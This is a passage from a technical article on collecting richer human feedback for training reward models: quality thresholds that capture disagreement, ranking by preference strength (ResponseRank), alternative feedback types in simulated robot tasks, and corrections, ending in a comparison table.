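Pairwise votes can't fix these numbers. As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted votes unchanged, and here so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. Fang and colleagues therefore add two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which they call anchors. They could correspond to the boundaries between "bad", "normal" and "good". Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgments above each threshold. Then

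s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the lower threshold is 2 and the higher one is 4.

| Response | Judged above 2 | Judged above 4 | z₁ | z₂ | Mean r | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Responses A and B are equally good on average, and each would win half of their direct comparisons, but people disagree twice as much about B. A cautious developer could therefore prefer A, even though a direct vote would give no reason to prefer it.

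The thresholds must be far enough apart to provide different information, but not so extreme that nearly every response falls on the same side. They must also mean the same thing to every annotator. Suppose people's values for response A have a standard deviation of 1, but annotators differ in how strictly they apply the thresholds, also with a standard deviation of 1. The formula would give √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, which mixes differences in strictness with disagreement about the response.

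Because the method assumes a normal distribution, it can fail when annotators apply different criteria. If half the annotators judge an answer by accuracy and find it excellent, and half judge it by safety and find it dangerous, then 50% will place it above each threshold. This makes both z₁ and z₂ zero, so the formula divides by zero. More thresholds could reveal such a split, but would not identify the criteria behind it.

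Fang and colleagues tested the method on four preference data sets in which several people or AI judges had voted on each comparison. The data sets had no threshold labels, so they derived them from the scores of an existing reward model or an AI judge. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, adding threshold labels from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench to 83.8%, compared with 79.4% for the standard model and 78.7% for a model with a mean and standard deviation but no thresholds. In a separate test with a smaller model, the method outperformed nearly all the alternatives even when only half the threshold labels were available.

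These gains may not come from identifying the disagreement, because the threshold labels also reflect another AI model's judgments of quality, and none of the baselines had access to those labels. The method also didn't always help. With MultiPref, another of the four data sets, the version using DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2% on a second benchmark, compared with 59.3% for the standard model. An experiment with human threshold labels, and a baseline that learned from the same labels in an ordinary way, would show more clearly where the gains come from.

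### Recording the strength of a preference

Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a response. A stronger preference implies a larger difference in reward, and giving stronger preferences more weight helped in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment. *ResponseRank* uses the order of the strengths rather than their size, because annotators may differ in what they call a "clear" or "slight" preference.

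The method sorts comparisons into groups within which the strengths should be comparable, such as the comparisons made by one annotator. It then ranks those in each group from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial entry with a reward difference of zero at the bottom. Training makes this order as probable as possible under the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. With two comparisons, where x is the reward difference for the stronger preference and y the difference for the weaker one, the probability of the correct order is

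e^x / (e^x + e^y + 1) × e^y / (e^y + 1).

If the reward difference is 1.7 for the stronger preference and 0.5 for the weaker one, the probability of the correct ranking is 42%. If the reward model reverses the two differences, the probability falls to 17%, so training favours the larger difference for the stronger preference. A comparison in a group of its own gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can combine comparisons that have strength labels with others that don't.

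Using preference strength reduces the data needed to learn differences in reward, which helps because a typical data set contains only a few votes on each pair. In theory, it doesn't make anything more identifiable, because the Bradley-Terry model already determines these differences if enough people vote on each pair, and *ResponseRank* has the same guarantee under similar conditions. Strength also doesn't separate the criteria, because A has the same advantage of 0.6 in both medicine pairs and annotators should prefer it equally strongly in both.

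The results depend greatly on where the strengths come from. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotations per comparison, and tested them on RewardBench 2, repeating each experiment 30 times.

- When they used the agreement between the four annotators as the measure of strength, accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. The method needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the standard result.
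- When annotators stated whether their preference was slight or clear, the gain was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).
- Response times worked poorly, even when the researchers compared times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length.

Response times may have failed here because the MultiPref times also included writing justifications and other annotation work. They were informative in simulated data and in the separate experiment with tilted bars that Xing analysed. Agreement between annotators succeeded, but using it requires the developer to pay several annotators for each comparison. It is also an imperfect measure of preference strength, because the method would treat an even split between annotators who judge by accuracy and those who judge by safety as a weak preference.

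Some of the benefit on MultiPref came from the training procedure. Even with random strengths, the method did better than standard training on held-out MultiPref comparisons, apparently because the ranking loss reduced overfitting. On RewardBench 2, however, only informative strengths helped.

### Feedback other than comparisons

Developers collect comparisons partly because people find them easier than ratings, but that doesn't make them the most informative kind of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds in ten simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk and merging into traffic:

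- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two recorded movements
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a movement with a better one
- descriptions, which give a value to a type of situation and action
- comparisons between two such descriptions

A program generated all the feedback from the true reward. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. Robots trained with the two kinds of description generally performed best, although demonstrations worked better in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

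The descriptions were much more specific than the ratings and comparisons. The program grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster its average true reward, while a single rating or comparison covered up to 50 steps. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. The experiment also had a single true reward for each task, so it does not test whether any kind of feedback recovers separate criteria.

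The researchers averaged the predictions of six reward models, one for each kind of feedback, and also tried giving more weight to the more certain models. Combining the models matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but did no better than the average of the six in a walking task. Collecting more kinds of feedback is therefore not enough if the developer can't tell which to trust.

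Agreement between the learned and true rewards was also a poor guide to the robot's performance. In a task with a humanoid robot, a reward model trained on demonstrations had little correlation with the true reward but still produced nearly expert behaviour. To learn whether a new format helps, developers therefore have to test the trained system as well as the reward model.

For chatbots, corrections may be the most useful of these alternatives. When an annotator prefers medicine answer A, the choice normally doesn't show that the answer lacks a warning. If the developer asks the same annotator to improve the answer, the annotator may add the warning, and the edit shows what was wrong and where. The developer can then treat the edited answer as preferred to the original, in a comparison where little else differs. But correcting an answer takes more work than choosing one, and annotators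 can't correct a fault they don't notice.

The table compares these formats with an ordinary choice between two responses. The identification results assume unlimited data.

| Format | What it identifies | Main assumptions | Extra work for the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Differences in overall reward | Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model | None |
| "Equal" and "incomparable" as extra answers | Overall reward. With two criteria, also each contribution, except for their order and the scale of the conflict. With three or more, only the amount of conflict, up to the same scale | "Incomparable" means that criteria conflict; known features and varied pairs | Choosing from four answers instead of two |
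| Best of three, combined with pairwise choices | Average values and the correlations between responses, apart from a common scale and shift | Values follow a joint normal distribution | Reading a third response and ranking all three |
| Two quality thresholds | The average value of each response and the disagreement about it | Values follow a normal distribution; all annotators apply the same thresholds | Placing each response in one of three classes |
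| Strength of preference | Nothing beyond an ordinary choice, but may need less data | Stronger signals mean larger reward differences within a group | One more answer, or several annotators per comparison |
| Corrections | That the edited response is better than the original; no broader result | The annotator notices the fault and can fix it | Rewriting part of the response |
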